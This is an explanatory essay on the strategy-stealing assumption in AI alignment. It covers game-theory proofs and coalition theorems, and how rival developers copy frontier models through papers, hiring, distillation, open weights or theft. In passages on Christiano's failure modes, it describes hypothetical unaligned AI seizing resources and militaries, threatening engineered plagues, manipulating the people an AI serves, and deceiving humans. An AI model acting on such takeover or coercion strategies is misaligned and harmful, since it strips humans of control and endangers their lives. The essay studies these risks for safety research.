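# The strategy-stealing assumption and copying between rival AI developers

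## What the assumption says, and what it means to copy a rival

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that if an unaligned AI can use a strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a comparable group of people competing with it, helped by aligned AI, can use that strategy about as well. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its human principals want, and unaligned otherwise. The assumption comes from the study of AI alignment, which asks how to build aligned AI. Companies racing to build AI face the related, more practical question of whether a developer that has fallen behind can catch up by copying the leader.

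In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) supposed that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He wrote that one might then hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to go, in expectation, to things humans like.

The argument for that hope divides the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, the same share as the AI. If every human group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 contenders are in the same position and must have the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each contender's expected share is 1/100, and the human groups together expect 99/100. Jessica Taylor had already argued for this conclusion using theorems about coalitions in unit-sum games (games in which the players' shares always add up to one, so that one player's gain is another's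 loss).

"In expectation" means that the figure is an average over possible outcomes. If a single winner takes everything and each of the hundred contenders is equally likely to win, the humans' expected share is still 99%, though they have a one in a hundred chance of being left with nothing. They might also do better than 99%, since the human groups need not treat one another as rivals. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, noted in a comment under Christiano's post that the groups could join forces to shut the unaligned AI down.

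Shah was less sure how a 99-to-1 starting split would arise. In the scenarios that usually worry him, nobody solves alignment, developers deploy unaligned AI anyway, and that AI ends up with most of the resources. The split fits better with a world that has mostly solved alignment but where somebody still builds an unaligned system by accident or out of malice.

### Flexible influence

The argument depends on each human group being as good at acquiring influence as the AI. Christiano called this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Similarly sized" refers to resources, so humans with 1% of the world's resources are compared with an AI that has 1%. Christiano considered the assumption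 a plausible default and described eleven ways it could fail, the first being a failure to build aligned AI.

Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't need flexibility, because it can start turning land and machinery into what it wants at once. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they must keep their gains in a form they can use for purposes they choose later. The word "flexible" matters because humans could otherwise match the AI's land holdings and find that the land was good only for the AI's purpose. The assumption therefore amounts to a claim that keeping one's options open is only a small disadvantage. Money is the easiest case because, as Christiano put it, an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's way of earning money exactly and put the proceeds in a different bank account.

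The word "assumption" caused some confusion. Christiano meant a premise for other arguments, of the form "if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, this AI design leads to an acceptable outcome". Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, complained in the discussion that people, himself included, switched between the claim about influence and a stronger claim, that flexible influence would also get humans an acceptable future. The definition covers only influence, so humans could hold 99% of it and still use it badly.

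### Matching a strategy and reproducing a technology

The word "stealing" also misleads readers. It comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument proves that one player cannot have a winning strategy, because the other player could use it first. The proof doesn't involve taking anything from the opponent or even watching them. Dai nevertheless worried that an unaligned AI might follow a "cryptic" long-term strategy that an aligned AI could not observe or could not understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find the strategy, and so finding an equally good one without observing the rival at all. Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would then be a better name.

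He also asked how the procedure could be the same, given that an unaligned AI plans towards a fixed final goal and an aligned AI has no such goal. Christiano answered that, under the assumption, any plan that is good at shaping the distant future towards one fixed goal has a version that gathers flexible influence instead. The aligned AI looks directly for a plan that is good for its user, rather than working out the rival's plan and converting it. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than a plan that is useful for many different long-term goals. Dai was not persuaded. He wrote that a person playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the AI is getting into better positions but be unable to do anything about it, except hand every decision to another AI that plays simply to win.

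They disagree about whether an actor with different goals, or one that does not yet know its goals, can use the same strategy. A company that tries to copy another company's AI has a different problem, which is how to reproduce a piece of technical progress. The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given time, a follower is a developer that trails it, and the lag is the time the follower needs to reach a capability after the leader has shown it. Whether the follower can catch up depends on secrets, money, chips and skill, and the answer might be the same even if both companies had the same goals.

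"Copying" can mean reproducing a rival's technology or matching its strategy, and either can succeed where the other fails. A developer with a perfect duplicate of a rival's model still can't match the rival's strategy if it is unwilling to carry it out, for instance because the plan puts lives at risk. Conversely, suppose an unaligned AI discovers how to make computer chips at a tenth of the usual cost, sells them, and buys land with the profits. The plan works regardless of what the land is for, so any group of humans could carry it out if they had the manufacturing method.

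That example also shows how the two problems connect. A strategy that depends on a secret capability is open only to those who can develop the capability themselves or get it from whoever has it. Christiano's reply to Dai relies on the first route, arguing that an aligned AI that is just as good at discovering useful facts would also discover the cheap manufacturing method. But the humans may not have an AI of comparable ability. They may be behind because of an alignment tax, the capability, time or money that a developer gives up to make its system aligned, or for some other reason. If so, how much of the strategy they can match depends on how fast they can copy, and they could lose a great deal if the lag is long. At the extreme, the holder of the secret gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, before anyone else can respond.

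### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program that passes information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train the network by giving it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

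The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Post-training refines the base model, for example through further training on material from one field, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less processing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Since the start of 2025, a growing part of the improvement in AI systems has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, with filters, web access and other tools, and releases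 it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while users of a closed-weight model can only send it requests and read its answers.

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and much of that pays for compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The other inputs are data, algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model) and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates each of these inputs, and the trained model, for "excludability", or how easily a holder can keep others from using it.

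 The ratings in this policy paper, which dates from 2024, stand below beside the usual way for a follower to get each item.

| Item | Excludability | How a follower gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | Buys chips, or rents time on someone else's |
| Data | Medium | Collects it, pays for it or generates it |
| Algorithms | Low | Reads about them, hears of them or reinvents them |
| Talent | Medium | Hires or trains people |
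| Trained model | Medium | Downloads the weights if they are public; otherwise trains its own model or steals one |

Compute is different because chips are physical objects. A chip's owner can cut off anyone else's access to it, and two developers cannot use the same capacity at once. A follower also cannot easily make its own chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML makes. By contrast, once a method is published, anyone who has downloaded the paper can copy it and pass it on at almost no cost, even if the original host takes it down.

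Still, a follower that can copy better algorithms has to buy less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithms have become roughly two to six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a follower that obtains the current methods needs between a half and a sixth of the compute that the same performance required a year earlier. But the follower also has to catch up with the leader's next model, and the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

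### The routes from leader to follower

A follower can copy a leader in five main ways:

- It can read the leader's published papers and code and apply the methods in them.
- It can hire people who worked for the leader and who know what succeeded there and what failed.
- It can collect the outputs of the leader's model (the teacher) and train a model of its own (the student) on them, a technique known as distillation.
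- It can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or modify them.
- It can steal technical secrets or the weights themselves, by hacking or with the help of an insider.

A leader has some control over most of these routes. It can keep its weights private and stop publishing its research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that frontier developers would share less about their algorithms, citing how much less OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Outputs are harder to withhold because they are what a company sells when it sells access to a model. A leader can use contracts, intellectual property rights and criminal law against the remaining routes, but these work imperfectly, and least well across borders. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

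The routes also give the follower different things. A paper or a former employee provides knowledge, but the follower still needs its own data and compute to train a model. Weights are the finished model, so a follower that has them can skip that training, and running a single copy takes relatively little compute. But weights do not include the data, training methods or chips used to produce them, so a follower that wants to build the model's successor still has to get those elsewhere.

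## What game theory proves about copying

"Strategy-stealing" first referred to a method of proof for two-player games. The mathematician John Nash devised it in the 1940s for Hex, a board game that Piet Hein had invented in Denmark in 1942. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. Once placed, the stones never move or leave the board. Each player has one pair of opposite sides and wins by joining them with a chain of their own stones.

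Nash showed that the first player can always win with perfect play. His argument has five steps:

1. Hex is finite, involves no chance and hides nothing from either player. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw.
2. Hex has no draws. On a full board exactly one player has a connecting chain, because the only way to block an opponent completely is to finish a chain of one's own. So one of the two players has a winning strategy.
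3. Suppose the second player has it.
4. The first player can then put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and play on as if she were the second player, using the winning strategy with the board reflected so that the two pairs of sides change places. If the strategy calls for the cell where the ignored stone stands, she puts a stone on some other free cell and ignores that one instead.
5. The ignored stone cannot hurt her, because in Hex an extra stone of one's own is never a disadvantage. So she wins. But then both players win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

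The argument requires the game to be symmetric, since otherwise the first player could not use a strategy designed for the second. An extra move must also be harmless. Finally, draws must be impossible, or else the argument proves only that the second player cannot force a win. Tic-tac-toe meets the first two conditions but allows draws, and perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

Chess does not meet the condition that an extra move can never hurt. In positions called zugzwang, every legal move makes things worse for the player to move, who would rather pass but isn't allowed to. Nobody knows whether perfect play gives either side a win. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that allowing players to pass would make the argument work. White could guarantee at least a draw by playing a winning move if one existed and otherwise passing, which would leave Black in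 the same position with no winning move either.

Go allows passing, and its empty board is symmetric. But since the 1930s the second player has usually received extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. A first player who passes takes over the second player's position on the board without getting those points, so a strategy that wins for the second player might lose for the first.

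### Existence without a recipe

Nash's proof covers the usual 11-by-11 board and every larger one, but it does not show players what the winning strategy is. Researchers published the first explicit strategy for a 7-by-7 board in 2002, and by 2013 computer searches had solved every opening move on 9-by-9 boards but only one on a 10-by-10 board. The 11-by-11 board has about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ possible positions.

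In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman studied how hard it is to find a winning move in games where strategy-stealing proves that one exists. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for two simple classes of game. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving these problems.

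This matters for Christiano's answer to Wei Dai, which was that an aligned AI could search for and find a strategy as good as its rival's. The difficulty of the search is not an objection if both AIs search equally well, because the rival has to find its strategy too. But if the rival is better at searching, the humans might have an equally good strategy available and never discover it.

The proof also gives no reason to imitate an opponent, since the strategy that the first player "steals" turns out not to exist. Actual imitation often goes badly. In mirror Go, the second player answers each move by playing at the diagonally opposite point, and the opponent can beat this by fighting for the centre, which has no opposite point.

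A reader of Christiano's post raised a similar objection with two equally fast gunfighters. If one waits to see the other's strategy and that strategy is "shoot first", he learns it too late to copy it. Another reader replied that the strategy-stealing assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone should copy a rival, and that either gunfighter could have decided to shoot first without watching the other. This answers the objection to the assumption as Christiano stated it, but it doesn't help the gunfighter who waited, or a developer who plans to let a rival go first and then catch up.

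### Taylor's unit-sum game

Unlike Hex, in which two players take turns, Christiano's argument involves a hundred contenders who act at once and divide the future among themselves. He therefore relied on Jessica Taylor's theorems about coalitions.

In Taylor's game, each of *n* players simultaneously chooses an action from the same set. Each player receives a share of the total. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world, *x*, that players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nobody else's share changes.

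A coalition is a set of players who act together. Its policy is a probability distribution over the actions of all its members, so they can coordinate, for example by all acting on the result of one coin toss. Its share is the sum of its members' shares. Taylor looked for policies that guarantee a coalition a large expected share for every possible value of *x*.

Her earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, explains why the unknown fact matters. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and a solar panel absorbs only one of the two colours. An AI is buying panels for a user who has no opinion about the sun. If 60% of the panels that everyone buys are green-absorbing, the AI can match everyone else's bets by spending 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue. The user then produces the same percentage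 of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns.

Taylor's first theorem is that, for any number of players and any fraction short of the whole, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can secure at least that fraction of the total. To prove it, she used a game in which players each pick a number and those who picked the most popular number split everything equally. Suppose 100 players choose from the numbers 1 to 1,000. A coalition of 51 draws one number at random, and all its members pick it. Their number is certain to be the most popular, and each of the 49 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked it too. Together, the outsiders expect less than 0.1% of the total, although they are 49% of the players. Adding more numbers brings their expected share arbitrarily close to zero.

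So no strategy can guarantee a minority a fair share in every symmetric game. Christiano's example avoids this problem because the humans start with 99% of the resources. If unaligned AI started with most of the resources, as in the scenarios that usually worry Rohin Shah, the humans would be the minority and could not count on keeping their share.

The second theorem supports Christiano's arithmetic. Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than one. Then, given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that secures an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *x* is.

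The proof constructs that policy:

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single group of *m* players with one joint policy. Since the coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, *m* is at most *n*/*k*.
2. The coalition is then large enough to form *k* − 1 groups of *m* members each. Any members left over can do as they please.
3. Each group draws its members' actions at random from the outsiders' policy, independently of every other group.
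4. There are now *k* groups of equal size, counting the outsiders, and all of them follow the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share for any given *x*.
5. Those *k* equal shares add up to at most one, so the outsiders expect at most 1/*k*. The coalition gets everything else, which is at least (*k* − 1)/*k*.

If one of 100 players is outside the coalition, *k* is 100 and *m* is 1, so the coalition forms 99 groups of one. Suppose the outsider plans to take one action with probability 70% and another with probability 30%. Each of the 99 members then chooses separately at random with the same probabilities. That puts all 100 players in the same position, as in Christiano's argument, and the coalition expects 99/100 of the total. Its members don't need to know what the actions do or why the outsider favours the first one.

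### When the groups don't divide evenly

The coalition keeps its full proportional share in that example because its 99 members divide exactly into groups the size of the opposition. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, used a five-player game to show what can happen when a coalition doesn't divide this way. Each player chooses red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the whole prize equally. If all five choose the same colour, they all share it.

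Suppose three players form a coalition against the other two, and one outsider chooses red and the other blue. If all three coalition members choose blue, the outsider on red is alone and takes everything. If two choose blue and one chooses red, three players are on blue and two on red, so the two on red, one from each side, get half each. The remaining possibilities are the same with the colours reversed. The coalition therefore gets at most half, although it has three fifths of the players, even if it sees the outsiders' choices before making its own.

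Taylor's theorem also guarantees half here. Three fifths is more than one half but less than two thirds, so *k* is 2. Two of the three coalition members can copy the outsiders by choosing one colour each, but the third has no partner and ends up in the larger group whichever colour he picks. His share goes to the two pairs. If the pair inside the coalition keeps its winnings, he gets nothing, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only the coalition's total.

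The shortfall grows with the number of leftover members and shrinks with the number of groups, so it is always small when the coalition is many times larger than the opposition. The table applies Taylor's theorem to 100 players.

| Outsiders | Coalition | Groups that copy the outsiders | Members left over | Share the coalition can secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 groups of 1 | 0 | 99% |
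| 3 | 97 | 32 groups of 3 | 1 | Just under 97% |
| 30 | 70 | 2 groups of 30 | 10 | 66.7% |
| 40 | 60 | 1 group of 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 49 | 51 | 1 group of 49 | 2 | 50% |

Armstrong extended his game to as many colours as there are outsiders, and this version shows that no better guarantee is possible for any row of the table. Sixty players can copy a group of forty only once, with twenty players left over. Symmetry implies that two groups of forty do equally well if they behave alike, but not how a group of twenty compares with a group of forty. If large groups can do things that small ones can't, the leftover twenty might be worth very little.

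### Knowing the rival's policy

In Taylor's second theorem, the coalition chooses its policy after the outsiders' policies are given, so it has to know what they are, as Taylor noted. It needs to know only the odds of each outsider's possible actions, not which one the outsider will take, but even the odds are a lot to know about a rival with reasons to hide its plans.

The solar panels show why this knowledge can be essential. Suppose two buyers have equal budgets and share the world's energy in proportion to the working panels they own. The rival has found out that the sun will turn green and spends its whole budget on green panels. A buyer who copies the rival gets half the energy. A buyer who can't see the rival's purchases might hedge by spending half on each colour, and would then have half as many working panels as the rival and get a third of the energy. Buying only green panels would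 have been better, but would have brought in no energy if the rival had learned that the sun would turn blue and bought only blue panels. No policy chosen without knowing the rival's purchases guarantees half the energy.

If there were no unknown fact, a majority that acts as one could manage without knowing its rival's policy. Its contest with everyone else would be a two-sided game with a fixed total. For finite games of that kind, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if one side has a good reply to each of the other's policies, it also has a single policy that is good against all of them. So the majority needs to observe its rival mainly because the rival may know something about the world that the majority doesn't. Dai's worry about "cryptic" strategies concerns this case.

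However, a single policy of that kind might require the whole majority to coordinate its random choices in secret. Taylor thought this implausible, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The copying policy in her second theorem avoids this problem because members need to coordinate only within groups the same size as the group of outsiders. A majority that copies does not need to be better organised than its opponents, but it does need to know what they are doing.

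A player without a majority behind it may also need to know how its opponents play to be sure of an equal share. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies when a lone learner can secure an equal share against two or more opponents in a symmetric game with a fixed total. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy secures an equal share against any opponent, but with more players it may not. In one of the paper's examples, three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority gain half a point each and the third loses a point. If both opponents always choose the same number, the learner must always choose it too to break even. A learner who doesn't know which number that is and tosses a coin each round loses half a point per round on average.

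Ge and colleagues proved that a learner can be sure of an equal share only if its opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the learner to work out what they are doing. If the opponents use different strategies, there are games in which the learner cannot secure an equal share even when those strategies never change. If they all use the same strategy but can change it freely to exploit the learner, there are also games in which nothing the learner does guarantees an equal share.

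Under those conditions, plain copying works quite well. Ge and colleagues considered a learner who repeats what one opponent did in the previous round. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and an equal share is 0. Over *T* rounds, the copier's expected average payoff is at least −(*V* + 1)/*T*, where *V* measures how much the opponents' changes of strategy alter the payoffs over the contest. If *V* is 9 over 1,000 rounds, the copier's expected shortfall from an equal share is at most 0.01 per round. If *V* is 500, that limit rises to about 0.5. They also proved that no other method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than in proportion to *V*/*T*. Because all the opponents play alike, the copier can imitate any of them, whereas some other imitation rules require identifying the best performer.

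Copying one round late therefore loses little against opponents who change slowly, but it can lose a lot against opponents who change fast. The guarantee is also an average over many rounds, so it doesn't protect a copier if a single early round can settle the whole contest, as it does for the gunfighters.

Ge and colleagues also tested learners that train without regard to their opponents. In the three-player game, they fixed both opponents to choose 1 with probability 51% and 0 with probability 49%, which made always choosing 1 slightly profitable. An algorithm that learned from the opponents' behaviour chose 1 in every run and gained about 0.01 points per game. Other agents trained by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, as several strong game-playing systems have done. In 42% to 52% of runs, these agents ended up always choosing 0 and lost about 0.01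 points per game, although some had started from the opponents' actual strategy. In a 30-player game designed to mislead self-play, the self-play agents lost 12.67 points per game, while the algorithm that learned from its opponents gained one point.

These results count against the idea that an AI can match a rival without observing it, at least in games where success depends on doing what others do, because an agent can reason perfectly well and still settle on the wrong convention. The results don't undermine the humans' 99% in Christiano's example, because there the unaligned AI is the lone player. A single company among many rivals is closer to the learner's position, although a real market isn't symmetric and the total at stake isn't fixed.

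### Turning someone else's plan into one's own

To copy a rival's policy, a coalition must be able to carry it out as well as know it. In Taylor's game it always can, because every player chooses from the same list of actions and an action has the same effect whoever takes it. She pointed out that in the real world, how someone should go about gaining resources depends on their own situation, such as where they are.

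Suppose one mining company digs at a spot on its own land because there is copper underneath. A second company gains nothing by digging at the corresponding spot on its own land, and it can't dig on the first company's. It could instead copy the rule "dig where your surveys show the most copper". Taylor therefore proposed interpreting the actions in her model as rules of this kind, which turn a player's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But an observer sees only the hole, and many rules would have led a company to dig there. Taylor wrote that it wasn't obvious how to interpret another agent's policy in a form that could be copied, and she left the problem open.

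Even finding the right rule might not be enough. If the second company's land has no copper, it can follow the rule perfectly and still get nothing. In that case the game was never symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't apply when the total is not fixed, as in a game Wei Dai described in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*.

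### What the theorems contribute to the assumption

Shawn Hu (2021), in *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety*, concluded that very little of this mathematics carries over to AI. The Hex argument is about two players who take turns, and it doesn't show what the winning strategy is. Taylor's first theorem concerns a very specific type of game, and her second assumes both a large coalition and prior knowledge of the other players' strategies. Hu did not think these results gave Christiano's model much support.

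Hu's main complaint was that the contest between humans and unaligned AI is not symmetric. A much more intelligent AI may be able to take actions that no group of humans can. Even if both sides could take the same actions, people could not easily work out and copy the plan of an AI that was deceiving them. Hu argued that repairing the framework by removing these differences would amount to solving most of what people call the alignment problem, so the assumption would not be a useful way to break that problem into smaller parts. Hu still found the framework helpful as "a tool for managing certain intuitions about competition", especially in contests that depend on a single resource. In the computer game StarCraft, for example, the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run, and an opponent can see that income matters without stealing any secret.

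A commenter replied that Christiano's inference seemed perfectly plausible given the assumption, but that the assumption itself was false. Taylor's second theorem supports the inference from equal ability to proportional shares, with no loss from leftover members in a 99-to-1 split. But the theorem assumes equal ability, in the form of symmetry, so it isn't evidence that humans with aligned AI would be as good at gaining influence as an unaligned AI. That depends on what each side can do, knows and is willing to risk.

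## The case for the assumption and where its author expects it to fail

Christiano thought the assumption plausible, though he did not claim to have a proof that humans with aligned AI could match an unaligned AI. He reasoned that the distant future depends roughly on which outcomes are physically possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has over the choice among them.

People today can hardly change what is possible in the long run, which depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions would change the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Christiano also expected powerful actors with different preferences to stop wasting resources eventually, because waste leaves room for a change that all of them would prefer. He admitted that bargaining between them might fail.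 If it succeeds, then apart from causing extinction, people today affect the distant future mainly by shifting influence from some preferences to others.

Control of resources is one of the main sources of influence, and most ways of getting resources work no matter who uses them. So a plan that enriches an unaligned AI should usually enrich any group of humans that starts with the same resources.

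Some strategies give influence to other people who share the strategist's values. For example, a trader might do business only with like-minded traders so that the profits stay among them. Another trader can copy this strategy if their values are at least as common. Someone with only three like-minded people can't, because they would have too few trading partners. Christiano concluded that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always true.

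He was less sure about strategies that don't involve resources. A parliament might have obscure rules that favour one set of values, and people with other values can't use the same manoeuvres. They might set up a different parliament, if they have kept that option, but he thought it unclear whether even that would let them use the strategy.

### What copying should prevent

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay that builds on Christiano's post, explains the stakes with an investor who has $100 and mistakenly gives $50 to a rival firm that won't return it. If the rival then triples its money every year while the investor only doubles the remaining $50, the investor will own less than 2% of the total after ten years, and that share will keep falling towards zero. Humanity could lose nearly all its influence in the same way if it gives an AI some power it can't take back and then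 grows more slowly than the AI.

Copying would stop the second part of that process. By the same reasoning as in Christiano's 99-to-1 example, if humanity gives away 10% of its power and then copies the AI's strategies, it should keep the other 90%, on average. Humanity doesn't need to copy strategies that don't increase the AI's power. If the AI turns its 10% into paperclips, for example, that 10% is wasted, but humanity loses nothing more.

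According to the essay, the copying might fail because humans don't understand what the AI is doing, or because they understand it but can't do it themselves. For example, a hedge fund may hide its trading methods, and a competitor that learns the fund trains a machine learning model on past prices still needs engineers who can build one. More detail can make up for less skill. With the fund's source code and data, a competitor without good engineers could run the same method, while a very skilled competitor might need to know only that the goal is to make money. The essay therefore treats interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally, as a way for humans to learn an AI's strategies well enough to use them.

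### The eleven failures

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's post, found it useful but wrote that the list of eleven failures felt like a "grab-bag of considerations" and asked what the items had in common. In a comment under the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them under three causes: some goals are easier to gather influence for than others; the total at stake is not fixed, so an actor can gain by threatening or risking its destruction; and humans want things other than influence over the distant future.

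The table arranges the list by these causes and keeps Christiano's numbering. Finnveden put failures 4, 5 and 6 under two causes and left out 2 and 10.

| Cause | Failure | How serious Christiano thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals are easier | 1. Developers can build smart AI but not aligned AI | The most important failure |
| Some goals are easier | 3. Institutions pursue agendas of their own | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
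| Some goals are easier | 9. Actors with simple goals coordinate better | Probably not a big problem |
| Some goals are easier; humans want other things | 4. Humans are physically fragile | No overall estimate; extreme protective measures almost certainly unnecessary |
| Some goals are easier; humans want other things | 5. Rivals can manipulate the humans whom an AI serves | Possibly worse than physical fragility |
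| Some goals are easier; humans want other things | 6. Some values are easier to persuade people of | More important than fragility |
| Humans want other things | 11. Humans spend on the present and have scruples | Probably not a big deal, but not confident |
| The total is not fixed | 7. Bargaining rewards threats | Unsure; could be a big deal |
| The total is not fixed | 8. Reckless actors take risks that others won't | Not a big deal |
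| Outside the grouping | 2. Values change over generations | Not a major worry |
| Outside the grouping | 10. Influence inside simulated worlds works differently | Not a major worry; no obvious reason for copying to fail |

### AI alignment

Suppose developers know how to build very capable AI, but every such system tries to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one is then a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Other people may have the same chips, money and technical knowledge as that rival, but their own AI would keep whatever influence it gained for itself.

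In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why this could do so much damage. He compared unaligned AI to a workforce with ten bad employees for every human. People couldn't easily take the work back, because nobody else could do it as efficiently. By the time they noticed the problem, the AI systems might also be running most of the militaries that mattered and be able to stop them. In Christiano's default picture, the result looked less like a war than like a very rich person who gives instructions, finds that nothing happens and never learns whom to hold responsible.

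In the same interview he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, taking into account the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100%.

Institutions raise a milder version of the problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue things that are easy to measure, a society that relies on them might drift towards those things. Christiano thought institutions were much worse than people at defending their own interests. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one person, but it pays out most of its gains as wages and dividends. When it behaves antisocially, the reason is usually that influential people want it to make money.

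### Human fragility

An AI that reliably serves people has to keep them alive, because they want to live and may also be the only source of information about what the AI should eventually do with the influence it gathers. "Do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only if the human is alive. An AI with the goal of making paperclips doesn't depend on anyone's survival, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on.

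Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complex infrastructure. Christiano left open whether this would be a greater liability than humans' dependence on ecosystems. He thought people could go into cold storage as a last resort and come back later, though most would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same point about unequal vulnerability: the death of all humans might increase an AI's power but can't increase humanity's. It suggests copying the AI's way of thinking instead of its actions. People would learn how the AI came up with a clever plan to kill everyone, and use that kind of reasoning for their own purposes. Christiano gave Wei Dai a similar answer, imagining an aligned AI that searches for plans with the same procedure as its rival. But if the plague works because machines survive it and people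 don't, there may be no plan of equal value for humans to find, however good the procedure is.

### Persuasion

A rival may be able to gain control by manipulating people instead of killing them. In Christiano's example, an aligned AI has the goal of doing "whatever Paul wants", so someone who changes what Paul wants gains control of everything the AI does. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only in extremely controlled settings. But people may find it much harder to give up contact with one another than to avoid physical dangers, so Christiano thought manipulation might be the worse problem.

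Persuasion can also shift influence between groups of humans with no AI involved. It might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle set of values. Supporters of the simple ideology can then gain influence by recruiting, and people with subtler values can't match them, however much they spend, if their message is less persuasive. Christiano ranked this above fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists.

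He endorsed some kinds of argument and deliberation, so he did not count every change of mind as a loss. But he would not accept the outcome if a brute-force search found an argument that converted people to maximising complexity. In his interview with Filan he worried more generally that AI will change how people talk to each other and think about what they want. A society that went wrong this way would be happy with the result, and nobody outside it would be there to notice the mistake. Tracking who controls which resources wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the same people might still control everything.

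Christiano worried less about ordinary change between generations, although he called it the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future had no clear way to secure them, because his descendants would inherit his influence and want something else. Christiano was inclined to accept such changes, since his own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to hand over control to their successors. He was less comfortable with new kinds of change, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

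### Coordination around simple goals

Two AIs with simple goals can combine them. If one wants to make paperclips and the other staples, they can agree how many staples are worth one paperclip and run all their factories towards that joint goal. People who don't yet know what they want can't set such an exchange rate. They have to agree instead on who will control the gains from working together, and they may waste effort on disputes about it. Christiano worried that unaligned AIs with 1% of the resources might form a very efficient coalition while the humans failed to form 99 others that could compete with it. Taylor's theorem doesn't address this worry, because it assumes that each group can do whatever the AIs can do.

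Christiano thought people had good enough ways to cooperate. They could divide the gains fairly, appoint a trusted party, or vote to rule out certain uses of what they had jointly produced. They could also hold a lottery. Suppose ten people with equal resources put everything into one pool and agree to draw a name later. Each has a one-in-ten chance of controlling the whole pool, so their expected shares are unchanged, and in the meantime they have no reason to argue about how to use it. They can also think about what they want and bargain over the pool before anyone knows who will win.

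All these arrangements work best among people who trust each other or have similar preferences. Dai doubted that coordination would be so easy, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. Christiano argued that the problem can be no bigger than the efficiency a large coalition gains. Nobody knows how large that gain would be for AIs that can merge their goals.

### Spending on the present

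Humans care about many things besides the distant future. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9% of the total. The AI's share of long-run influence is therefore 1/10.9, or about 9%, which Christiano rounded to 10%.

He regarded this as a one-time advantage that the majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers. It also matters less if one counts only people's preferences about the long term, because people who would rather spend their money now give up influence they didn't much want.

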